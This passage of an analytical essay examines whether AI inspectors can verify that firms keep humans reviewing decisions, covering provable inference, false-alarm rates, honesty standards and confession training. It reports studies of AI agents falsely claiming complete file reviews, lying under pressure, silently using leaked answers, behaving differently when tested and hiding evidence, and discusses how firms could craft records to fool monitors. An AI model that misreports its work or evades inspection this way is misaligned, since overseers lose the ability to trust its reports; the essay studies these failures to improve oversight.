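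The layers cover operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This suits a limit on self-improving AI, since a developer would struggle to hide the training of a frontier model within a margin of error. Approving warehouse closures takes far less computing. If an AI system processed 5,000 tokens, or fragments of words, for each of the logistics firm's 4,000 daily approvals, it would process 20 million tokens a day. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a large cluster, one chip could do this in less than three hours. The firm could hand over every decision it makes to AI without using enough computing for anyone to notice.

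### Proving which model produced an output

Even when the inspector has a complete set of outputs, it may not know which AI system produced them. A firm might declare a well-tested model and run another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a cryptographic solution to this problem. The provider commits to a particular model, much as a firm commits to a log entry by publishing its hash. It can then attach a proof to each response showing that the committed model produced it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof that others can check without redoing the computation or seeing its secret parts, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

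FlashProve is working software that Anthropic has released as open source. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, reports that FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and proves about 111 tokens a second on one high-end chip. Proofs still carry a large overhead, which *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts at 70 to 95 times. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that proofs used to be many orders of magnitude slower than the model itself, and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

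Such proofs can identify the inspected party's model. Anthropic suggests they could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, a developer could prove that last year's model wrote a particular piece of training code. To reduce the work, the developer could commit to all the model's outputs and prove only a random sample.

For a model in everyday use, though, the proof may not describe exactly what happened. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which sometimes changes the next token. In Solberg's tests on a model with 32 billion parameters, the original and whole-number versions agreed on the most likely next token 86 percent of the time. Song objects that such systems prove the output of a substitute for the model that actually runs. Song instead leaves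 the model unchanged and spot-checks parts of its computation. A proof of either kind also covers only the output it comes with, so the developer could have used its new model to write adjacent code without requesting a proof.

The other use is to identify the inspector. Two rivals might agree on a model and on the exact questions it will answer about each file, but each would worry that the other had swapped the model or edited its answer. One possible remedy is to run the inspector in a trusted execution environment. Another is to compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity with those from a second run. *TOPLOC*, a method of this kind from 2025, detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. But whoever compares the fingerprints needs a copy of the model and has to read the same input. The rival could have a copy of the inspector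 but must not read the firm's files, so a proof works better here.

The whole-number arithmetic is also less of a problem here, because the parties can choose the whole-number version as their inspector and test it. The cost is modest because inspections are rare. Proving a 4,096-token request to Sable's 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents, and a file that takes a person six minutes to read would normally fit in a request that size. Proofs for 300 sampled files would take about eight hours on one chip and cost less than 20 dollars. However, Sable's proofs in their current form reveal some of the computation, so the firm could not simply pass them to its rival.

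The parties would have to check exactly what each proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks one token after up to 1,024 tokens of text. That could be enough for a one-word verdict on a short file. But FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so "Yes, except for 14 decisions in March" could reach the rival as "Yes". Sable covers the whole reply, including where it ends.

Spot checks are riskier for this purpose because changing one word can reverse a verdict. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every response and still pass. That may be tolerable for a customer checking whether a company is running a cheaper model.

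The proof must also tie the inspector's input to the log. Otherwise the firm could run the agreed model on an invented file and correctly prove that the answer was "yes". To prevent this, the firm can hand over hashes of its log entries in advance, and the rival can pick one at random that the input must match. The rival then knows that the firm ran the agreed model on a real log entry, but still doesn't know what the firm left out of the log.

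### Decisions that leave no computing record

The methods described so far cannot detect some delegation. A manager could run a small model on a laptop, or put the case to a public chatbot on a personal phone. The chatbot runs in another company's data centre, where the manager's request looks like any other customer's. A firm could ban both practices, but its rival could not tell from the firm's computing records whether staff obeyed.

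People can also act on an AI system's decision without using a computer. For example, a chief executive might read a recommendation to close a warehouse, then phone the staff and tell them to close it by Friday. The company's AI cluster may hold a perfect record of the recommendation, but the approval log would have no entry because there was no approval step.

A manager who follows AI advice on every point is even harder to detect, because nothing is missing from the log. It contains each recommendation, followed by a signed approval at a plausible time. If the firm has committed to all the AI's recommendations, the inspector can calculate how often managers agree with them, but it would still have to test the managers, for instance with planted errors, to find out whether they are thinking for themselves.

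Decisions made by phone are easier to expose, because major decisions usually have consequences that other people record. A warehouse closure, for example, ends a lease, stops wages and leads to a final power bill. An inspector could start with bank statements or landlords' records instead of the firm's log. For each closure, it would look for an approval whose hash the rival received before the closure. The inspector's sample can then include decisions that the firm never logged, so the sampling formula works again. If 1 percent of closures have no earlier approval, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If a firm has only 40 closures a year, the inspector can check them all.

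This method needs a list that the firm does not control. It also needs the firm to commit to its approvals promptly, or someone could write the missing approval after the warehouse closed. The firm might respond by recording a sham approval before every phone call, but the inspector could then examine that approval and question the manager who signed it.

Checking consequences does not reveal options that an AI system removed before anyone saw them. Suppose the firm's software cuts a list of 50 possible suppliers to three, and a manager chooses carefully among those three. The other 47 never receive a payment or a contract, so they appear in neither the bank's records nor the approval log. The inspector could discover them by asking for the original list, if the firm's commitment covers shortlists and the firm admits that the software makes them.

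If the firm hides how the work is really done, the best evidence may come from people who know. An auditor who visits repeatedly may meet them, and a whistleblower programme gives them a way to report what they know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A purchasing department of 30 people would struggle to conceal that software draws up its shortlists, while two executives who settle everything by phone could probably keep quiet for years.

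## How well AI systems can judge the evidence

Even if the records are genuine and complete, an AI inspector doing its best still has to tell compliance from pretence, which is the third premise. It must work out who made each decision and whether that person really considered it.

At the logistics firm, the evidence about a single warehouse closure might include a planning ticket, a long transcript from the AI agent that compared the sites, a change to the code that ranks warehouses, some chat messages and a signed approval. The approval looks fine by itself, but the transcript shows that the agent drafted the landlord's notice on Monday, a manager wrote "it's happening anyway, just sign it" on Tuesday, and a colleague signed on Wednesday. An inspector that put these events in order would suspect that the approval was a formality. The inspector could be wrong, though, because the manager's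 "it" might refer to another closure.

Part of this work is clerical, such as matching approvals to actions or noticing a missing step, and has right answers. Telling real review from pretence takes more judgment. An experienced manager may properly approve a simple plan in 40 seconds with the note "agreed", while a manager who read nothing may attach two thoughtful paragraphs written by a chatbot.

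### More reading than people can do

Suppose a large company's AI agents write 10 million tokens of transcripts and code a minute, or 2,000 files of 5,000 tokens each. At six minutes per file, 12,000 people would have to read around the clock to keep up. An AI inspector that could match this pace would read a day's approvals from the logistics firm in two minutes.

The volume of text is a good reason to use AI, but reading more of it may not settle whether a rival is keeping its commitments. Krywko's September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because auditors primarily need access to people. That is probably too pessimistic about an inspector that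 can read all the documents, but even that inspector would miss anything that was never written down.

Even specialists with very good access can struggle to interpret what they find. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. An AI inspector could face the same problem even after reading everything a firm has. The parties should therefore let it answer "cannot tell" and agree beforehand on what happens next, such as an interview or a live test.

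### What experiments have measured

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles part of the inspector's job. AI agents worked on tasks from HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses to test agents. Another model monitored each agent's actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be also pursuing a different task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. METR also measured the effect of showing the monitor the agent's reasoning.

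If stronger agents are better at hiding a second task, an inspector that is good enough today may fall behind as the inspected party upgrades its systems. Rivals would then need to upgrade and retest the inspector each time. The experiment also gave the monitor an advantage that an inspector of human control would lack. An agent acts through its computer, so a log can capture everything it does, but a manager's thinking leaves no such log.

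METR has also tested monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own agents. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The attackers were specialists, but a company with a lot to gain from cheating could hire specialists too.

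Tax work is a closer comparison to reading company files. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which supplies data for training AI, gives agents 50 professional assignments with 1,789 files in total, about 36 per assignment. The agents must investigate a client's records, notice issues the client may have overlooked and produce reliable tax work. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95 percent of the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes on 4.8 percent.

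These scores suggest that a current model would often get something important wrong in a complicated case file. An inspector should do considerably better on a narrower question, such as whether an approval came before a payment. The scores don't mean that the models overlook 90 percent of the issues, because an agent could find every issue and still fail on the quality of its tax return.

Similarly, when the research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involved judgment (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It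 then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI inspector could make the same kind of mistake if its search tool failed to open a folder of approvals and it reported that the firm had never approved the decisions recorded there.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. An AI inspector whose judgment fell short of a good employee's could go wrong in several ways:

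- It might rely on its first attempt. After finding a plausible approval, it could close the case and never return to it, even if a later message cast doubt on it.
- It might fail to pick out the key finding. Its report could list 40 late signatures and bury the fact that nobody reviewed any of the five largest closures.
- It might prefer text like its own to better human work. It could then treat a polished explanation from a chatbot as better evidence of review than a manager's blunt but accurate note, or treat a manager's sensible refusal of the software's advice as a mistake.

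Clear instructions could reduce some of these problems. For example, the parties could require the inspector to look for evidence against its first conclusion and to rank its findings by the size of the decision involved. The models are also improving quickly, so nobody should treat these scores as a lasting limit.

### An experiment on human control

METR's monitoring experiment tests whether a model can detect an agent's hidden task, and the work for Surge AI and Epoch tests professional skill. None of these experiments measures human control directly, so their scores can't substitute for estimates of how likely an inspector is to catch a sham review or accuse an honest manager.

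Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence. A promise that a named manager will review each warehouse closure is more precise, but there is still little evidence on how well an AI system can check whether the company keeps it.

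To test this directly, researchers would need to know how the people being inspected really behaved. They could hire 120 small teams of experienced managers to run a simulated logistics firm for a week, using software that recommends closures and suppliers. They would ask 60 teams to review every major decision properly. They would ask the other 60 to approve whatever the software recommended while trying to look diligent, and would pay them a bonus if they passed the inspection. The researchers would use screen recordings and planted errors to check what each team had done, while the AI inspector would see only the logs, code, tickets and messages.

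The researchers would then count how many sham teams the inspector caught and how many honest teams it accused. If it accused none of the 60 honest teams, they could be about 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 5 percent. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.5 percent, they would need about 600 honest teams, with none accused.

The honest group should include terse and disorganised managers, because an inspector is most likely to accuse them. In further rounds, the inspector could interview the teams, human auditors could review the same files, or the sham teams could practise against a copy of the inspector. A week-long simulation would not reproduce the approval fatigue that sets in over months, so the researchers would eventually have to repeat the test in working companies.

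### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose an inspector in such experiments caught 95 percent of the decisions that bypassed a human and wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of the others. If it performed equally well on 1,000,000 decisions at a large company, 100 of which bypassed a human, it would correctly flag 95 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 5,000 of the rest, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right.

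This happens because there are so many more compliant decisions to be wrong about. With the same inspector, the share of correct flags rises steeply as bypasses become more common:

| Bypasses per 1,000,000 decisions | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9 percent |
| 1,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16 percent |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | about 4,950 | 66 percent |

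Even in the first row, the flags save a lot of work. At six minutes a file, people would need 100,000 hours to read all one million decisions. Reading only the 5,095 flagged ones would take about 510 hours and could uncover 95 of the 100 bypasses. But a rival that treated every flag as a breach would be wrong about 5,000 of the 5,095.

Checking only a small random sample can still produce false alarms. If the inspector makes 300 random checks and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of compliant decisions, it has a 78 percent chance of flagging at least one decision at a fully compliant firm. Even 12 checks a year, which could be enough to deter cheating in the repeated game between the two firms, would produce a false alarm at a compliant firm in about one year out of 17.

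### Second reviews and verdicts on totals

The inspector can send each flagged decision to a second review. If that review has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real bypasses but only 25 of the 5,000 false alarms. Of the decisions still flagged, 78 percent would be real bypasses.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. If half of the false alarms have a cause that also misleads the second review, about 2,500 of them remain after it and the share of correct flags drops to 3.5 percent. If the inspector flags a manager because her notes are short, the same model will probably flag her again when it rereads them, and a model that favours its own output may be particularly reluctant to overturn its first finding. A second review should therefore use different evidence, such as an interview in which the manager explains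 the decision, and preferably a different model or a person. The company will also want a chance to contest a flag, although it may have to disclose more to do so.

The inspector could also turn its suspicion into a test that somebody else can run. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model to answer questions about the behaviour of other AI systems. The model would convert a question into a program, find data that meets the program's criteria, and let a person run the code to verify the result. One of his example programs checks whether a model deliberately does worse on tests. It gives the model the same tasks with and without a label saying they are part of a safety evaluation, then compares the quality of the answers.

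An inspector of human control could use the same approach for some of its work. It might write a short program that lists every closure with no earlier approval, and a person at the firm could run it and look up each result. That would greatly reduce the need to trust the inspector's reading. But Steinhardt's plan is for future research. A question such as "did the manager think about this?" is also hard to express as a program unless the inspector can also run tests on the manager.

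The relying party may also be satisfied with a verdict on the total. A rival mostly wants to know whether the company has handed its decisions to AI, which would involve many decisions, and has less reason to care which ones. If *f* is the share of decisions that the inspector flags, *d* its detection rate and *b* its false-alarm rate, an estimate of the share that bypassed a human is

(*f* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*).

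For the company in the last row of the table, the inspector flags 14,450 decisions, or 1.445 percent. The estimate is (0.01445 − 0.005) / (0.95 − 0.005), or 1 percent, which matches the true rate. The inspector can calculate this without knowing which of its flags are right.

Rare bypasses are much harder to detect this way. A fully compliant company would get about 5,000 flags, give or take 70 by chance, and a company with 100 bypasses would get about 5,095. The rival would also need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, because a rate of 0.51 percent instead of 0.50 would add about as many flags as 100 bypasses. To measure the rate that precisely, researchers would have to test the inspector on about half a million decisions known to be compliant.

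Combining the two methods works better. If the second review is independent, a compliant company gets about 25 flags, and a company with 100 bypasses gets about 115. The parties could then set a limit of, for example, 60 flags, which a compliant company would almost never exceed by chance. They would have to accept that a company could let a few dozen decisions bypass a human each year without failing. That might be tolerable for warehouse closures, but not for decisions where one violation could be catastrophic.

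### Records written to mislead

All these error rates apply only if the inspected party is not trying to fool the inspector. A company that wanted to cheat could shape its records to make an empty approval look like a careful one. Records can also become misleading without a plan to cheat. If managers notice that long notes attract fewer questions, they will write longer notes, whether or not they review the decisions any better.

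The company's AI systems may also hide evidence. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security. If the logistics firm's software concealed a bypass, the managers could sincerely but wrongly tell the inspector that they had approved everything.

AI systems may also act differently under inspection. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, the non-profit AI lab that Steinhardt leads. Researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason longer and more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but Steinhardt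 says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

The logistics firm's software might similarly refer more decisions to managers if it could tell that an inspector had sent them. Chiodo recommends finding ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems, but this matters less here because the inspector mainly needs to establish what the firm has already done. The inspector can compare the software's behaviour during a live test with the months of logs from before the inspection.

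### Open or closed inspectors

If the inspector is an open model, anyone can download its weights and run it. Both rivals can try it on their own files and look for cases where it favours one side. Researchers can also publish its error rates for others to check. Cotra similarly argues for publishing evidence about AI risk, because outsiders can then tell which evaluators are competent. Two rivals would keep most of their evidence secret, so public tests of the inspector would be especially valuable.

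But a company that means to cheat can study the model too. Suppose the inspector catches 95 percent of sham files. A company with its own copy of the model could rewrite a file until the copy accepted it. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, at least one of 100 versions would almost certainly pass. In practice the versions would resemble each other, so the company's chances would be lower. Even so, a detection rate measured on files that had not been refined this way would be a poor guide to how many refined files the inspector would catch.

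A closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private, makes rehearsal harder. The inspected company would still learn something from each verdict, but it might get one a week instead of thousands a day. The drawback is that both rivals would have to rely more on the model's owner. They could test the model with sample cases, and a cryptographic proof could show that the owner had not replaced it, but neither could examine the model itself for a hidden weakness or a tendency to underperform on purpose. This is worse if the rivals are AI developers, because one of them may own the strongest closed models and could rehearse in private while the other could not.

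If the best available model is closed, rivals that insist on an open inspector will get a weaker one. METR's monitoring experiment suggests that an inspector's capability relative to the systems it inspects affects what it catches.

The rivals could use an open model and still make rehearsal less useful by keeping part of the inspection unpredictable. Once the inspected party had handed over the hashes of its records, the two sides would randomly choose the files, the questions and one of several agreed models. A company could still rehearse against every model on the list, and models with similar training may miss the same things. Another reason to recheck old records later is that the company could not have rehearsed against models that did not exist at the time.

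Companies will find it harder to rehearse for planted errors if nobody knows which recommendations contain them. A company can use its copy of the inspector to polish a manager's notes, but that won't help the manager notice a false figure in a later proposal. The choice between an open and a closed model therefore matters most when the inspector can only read files.

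## What the inspector's honesty guarantees and what it leaves open

An AI inspector could judge the evidence correctly and still report something else, so the fourth premise is that it reports honestly. If it does, the relying party learns what the inspector believes, but may want to know more than that.

### Standards of honesty and truthfulness

An honest system states only what it believes, and a truthful one states only what is true. Evans and colleagues point out that an honest system must also be truthful if it is undeluded, meaning that it believes only what is true.

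Suppose an inspector reports that managers at the logistics firm examined every warehouse closure. If the inspector is honest, the rival can conclude that the inspector believes this. To conclude that the managers did examine every closure, the rival also needs the inspector to be right, which depends on genuine evidence and good judgment. If the inspector is truthful, meaning that what it says is true, the rival can conclude this from the report alone.

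Since no system is always right, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. They prefer this standard to honesty partly because a judge can compare a statement with the world without working out what a machine believes. Two rivals lose most of that advantage, because the one relying on the inspector's verdict can't see the inspected files to check it. That rival has to rely more on the inspector's honesty than an ordinary user would.

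Both standards concern only what a system asserts. Evans and colleagues also describe a "broadly truthful" system, which doesn't mislead with true statements and is informative, mostly cooperative, and open about the limits of its knowledge. They would like AI systems to be broadly truthful but consider the idea too vague for a general rule. Two rivals can define it more specifically in their own agreement.

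### How an honest report can fail the relying party

The simplest failure is staged evidence. If the firm writes a plausible review note for every closure that nobody reviewed, the inspector may believe the notes and honestly report that the firm complied.

An inspector can also answer only the question it was asked. Suppose the agreement requires it to report whether a manager approved every closure. The inspector finds that managers did, but notices that software has been choosing suppliers on its own for months. It answers "yes" and doesn't mention how the suppliers were chosen.

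An inspector that finds an unapproved closure can also decline to give a verdict. Honesty permits this, and a system that had no beliefs and never stated anything would satisfy all three definitions. Silence has a legitimate use, because the firm will want the inspector to refuse questions about prices and customers. Evans and colleagues note that such refusals protect a secret only if the system refuses whatever the answer would have been. The agreement therefore needs one list of topics the inspector always declines to discuss and another of topics on which it must answer, with agreed consequences if it doesn't.

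True statements can also mislead. An inspector might report that a manager signed every closure and that the median review took six minutes, without mentioning that the five largest closures took four seconds each. Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty allows this, although most people would call it dishonest. The parties should require the inspector to state only what it believes and not to try to mislead. Even this stronger requirement would allow the same report from an inspector that thought the median was a good summary.

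Finally, an inspector could open only three of 600 files and truthfully report, "I found no breach." If it instead reported that the firm had kept its promise, that could be a negligent falsehood, because the inspector could easily have read the rest. The parties should therefore ask for a verdict on whether the firm kept its promise, and not just for what the inspector found.

The table applies the original definitions to these cases.

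| Case | Honest? | Free of negligent falsehoods? | Broadly truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged evidence fools the inspector | Yes | Yes, if AI systems of the time could not have spotted the staging | Yes, if it expressed enough doubt |
| It answers only the question asked | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| It declines to report a breach | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| It misleads with true statements | Yes | Yes | No |
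| It reads three files and finds no breach | Yes | Yes | Only if it reveals how little it read |

### An honest inspector with its own aims

An honest inspector could still prefer that companies delegate more to AI. It might have picked up this preference in training, perhaps from a developer that earns more when companies delegate.

An inspector that wanted more delegation to AI would not necessarily go easy on cheats. In the repeated game between the two firms, both delegate permanently once an inspector exposes a breach, so such an inspector could get more delegation by ending the agreement than by covering up a violation. Honesty prevents it from inventing a breach, but it could search one firm's files for trivial lapses until it had enough to justify a "no". The relying party shouldn't assume that a negative verdict is reliable just because the inspector seems to favour AI.

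An inspector that also avoids trying to mislead could not plan its search to create a false impression, but its preference might still affect what it believes. Evans and colleagues call an extreme form of this "strategic delusion". A system that gains from a falsehood but may state only what it believes has an incentive to believe the falsehood. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes a test for a milder form, motivated reasoning, in which a model skews its reading of evidence towards a conclusion it has a stake in. Mythos 5.1 did this less than Mythos 5 and about as much as Claude Opus 5.

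The relying party can put the most trust in reports that leave the inspector little discretion. If the inspector reports that "Closure 212 has no approval dated before 3 March", it either believes this or is lying, and somebody can look up closure 212. Whether it can honestly report "I found no serious breach" depends on how hard it looked and what it counts as serious.

Follow-up questions can reduce that discretion. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification. For example, a user who suspects that an AI system's answer is misleading could ask whether independent auditors would judge it so. Rivals could require an inspector to answer questions such as these:

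- "What did you not examine?" An honest inspector that opened three files has to disclose the other 597 or refuse to answer.
- "What would change your verdict?" It might reply that it took "just sign it" to refer to a different closure, which gives the parties an assumption to check.
- "Did you notice anything relevant that the agreement doesn't ask about?" This would bring out the software that chooses suppliers.
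- "Would an inspector that opposed delegation reach the same verdict?" The answer may be wrong, but an inspector that knows its preference tipped a close case could not honestly answer "yes".

The parties should ask these questions after every verdict, including a "yes", and treat the inspection as inconclusive if the inspector refuses to answer. They also need to agree on the form of the answers, since a list of unread files could reveal secrets.

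The inspector's answers about its own reasoning are hard to verify. Evans and colleagues point out that without reliable tools for reading a model's internal states, people can check such answers only through indirect evidence. Answers about which files the inspector opened are easier to check, because a log records its actions. Such logs also let researchers directly measure whether current models report their own work accurately.

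### False reports of complete reviews

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers asked each agent to report the scope of its review and put no pressure on it to lie. They then compared the report with a record of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

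In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete. In another 27.5 percent it didn't disclose the gap, and in only 19.6 percent did it admit it. Anyone relying on these reports who threw out every one that admitted a gap would have 988 left, and only 366 of them, or 37 percent, would come from runs in which the agent had opened every file.

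The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of these defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that opened everything. Splitting the work among several copies of an agent, as an inspector with thousands of files might do, improved coverage. But whichever model did the work, agents hid the gap in at least 83 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete. More capable models in the same family were no more candid about their incomplete reviews.

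The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates may overstate how often it would occur in a short inspection with a checklist. The rates also don't prove that the models meant to deceive anyone, since an agent may lose track of what it has read. But if an inspector falsely states that it read every file, that is harmful to anyone relying on the inspection, whatever the cause.

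The parties can check this statement without trusting the inspector. A simple program can compare the inspector's log with the list of files and reject any verdict based on an incomplete search. That wouldn't guarantee a careful search, since 17.8 percent of the agents that opened every file saw less than half of the lines.

### Honesty under pressure

A different test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs. Earlier tests had often confused honesty with accuracy. To separate them, MASK asks a model what it believes, then puts it in a situation that encourages it to lie, and checks whether the two answers conflict. A model that believes something false can still pass. Among the models tested, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

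*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the MASK benchmark, which has more than 1,500 examples that apply six kinds of pressure. In one kind, private instructions give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. A firm might do the same by telling its AI system that managers had stopped reviewing closures and asking it to reassure the rival. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment with the MASK design in which about 83 percent of models gave in to pressure.

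Some newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives honesty rates of 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. But in September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily followed instructions to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was fake. Its written reasoning labelled such claims false, but the model still made them, partly on the grounds that they were "low-harm".

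An inspector must not make that exception, since it might consider a false "yes" about one small warehouse harmless. The rivals should also write the inspector's instructions together and let neither side change them alone. Anthropic has since released a successor, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these results don't describe its current model. But they do show that an upgrade can make an inspector less honest, so the parties need to test each new version.

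How honest a model appears can depend heavily on the test. Anthropic searched its models' training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done, and flagged about 0.20 percent of Claude Fable 5's. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, the same model falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two figures are compatible, because Anthropic's method flags only clear-cut cases and covers a much wider range of tasks. But a rival that saw only the first figure would trust Fable 5's file reviews far too much.

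Anthropic also gave models coding tasks with the solution accidentally left among the files. In 70.1 percent of attempts, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. This is closer to the misleading silence in the earlier cases than to a lie, and MASK would not detect it.

### How much honesty inspection needs

Suppose a future model passed all 904 MASK prompts that Anthropic used. If those prompts were a random sample of the situations an inspector would face, the parties could be about 95 percent confident that the model would lie in fewer than 0.33 percent of those situations. An inspector that lied 0.33 percent of the time and issued a verdict every week would have a 16 percent chance of giving at least one dishonest verdict in a year. That might be good enough for warehouse closures, since the firms' agreement can survive many missed breaches.

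However, an inspected party would not choose situations at random. If it found one wording that made the inspector lie, it could put that wording in every file. A rate of 95.4 percent averaged over many prompts would offer little reassurance, because the inspected party could start its search with the remaining 4.6 percent. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators also search for the worst cases and require that a system never lie to cover up a mistake. The rivals could each try to make the candidate model lie and compare results before they agree to use it.

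The inspector may also recognise these tests. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that used tools for interpreting the model's internal states. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the tools indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the model's behaviour changed. If a model is more honest when it suspects a test, the parties will overestimate its honesty in real inspections.

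Developers run many of these tests themselves, and outsiders can't always judge the results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who complained that OpenAI gave "barely any details" about its internal test for hallucinations (made-up statements) in GPT-6 Astra and didn't say how many questions it included. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Rivals would need to run their own tests, with enough cases and on the kind of evidence the inspector will read.

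No published measurement comes close to showing that a current model would report honestly on a party determined to corrupt it. Logs can partly make up for this, as can verdicts that cite specific evidence, because both reduce how much those relying on the inspector must take on trust.

### The inspected party's AI systems as witnesses

The rivals could question the AI systems that do the firm's work, rather than bring in an outside inspector. The logistics firm's software could report which closures it recommended and possibly that it sent a landlord's notice before anybody approved it. An outside inspector would have to piece this together from the records.

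OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments with a method that could help produce such testimony, and calls it an early proof of concept. After a model answers, it writes a second output, the confession, which lists what it was supposed to do and whether it complied. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it earned by cheating.

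In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward, since it's simpler to point to a known violation than to invent a convincing denial. They tested this with tasks that required sentences of particular lengths, using a judge model that was bad at counting. The trained model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever its true length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose during training to nearly 100 percent.

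Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this training cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 percent. It also worked better than equally capable outside monitors that could not see inside the agent. This is fairly strong evidence that a cooperative witness can reveal more than an outsider would find.

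The witness's owner has a stake in its answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge accepts an honest confession 90 percent of the time and a false denial 50 percent of the time. If each acceptance earns 1 point, confession earns 0.9 points on average and denial earns 0.5. If the owner deducts half a point whenever a model confesses, confession earns only 0.4, so training favours denial. An owner could cause this even with good intentions. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train bad behaviour away.

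A firm can also keep an honest AI ignorant. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. A firm could arrange this by denying its AI access to records of the phone calls in which executives decide on closures. It could also train a separate version to believe that managers review everything, and present that version for questioning. A cryptographic proof of which model answered would expose a swap, but not a model that the firm had misinformed all along.

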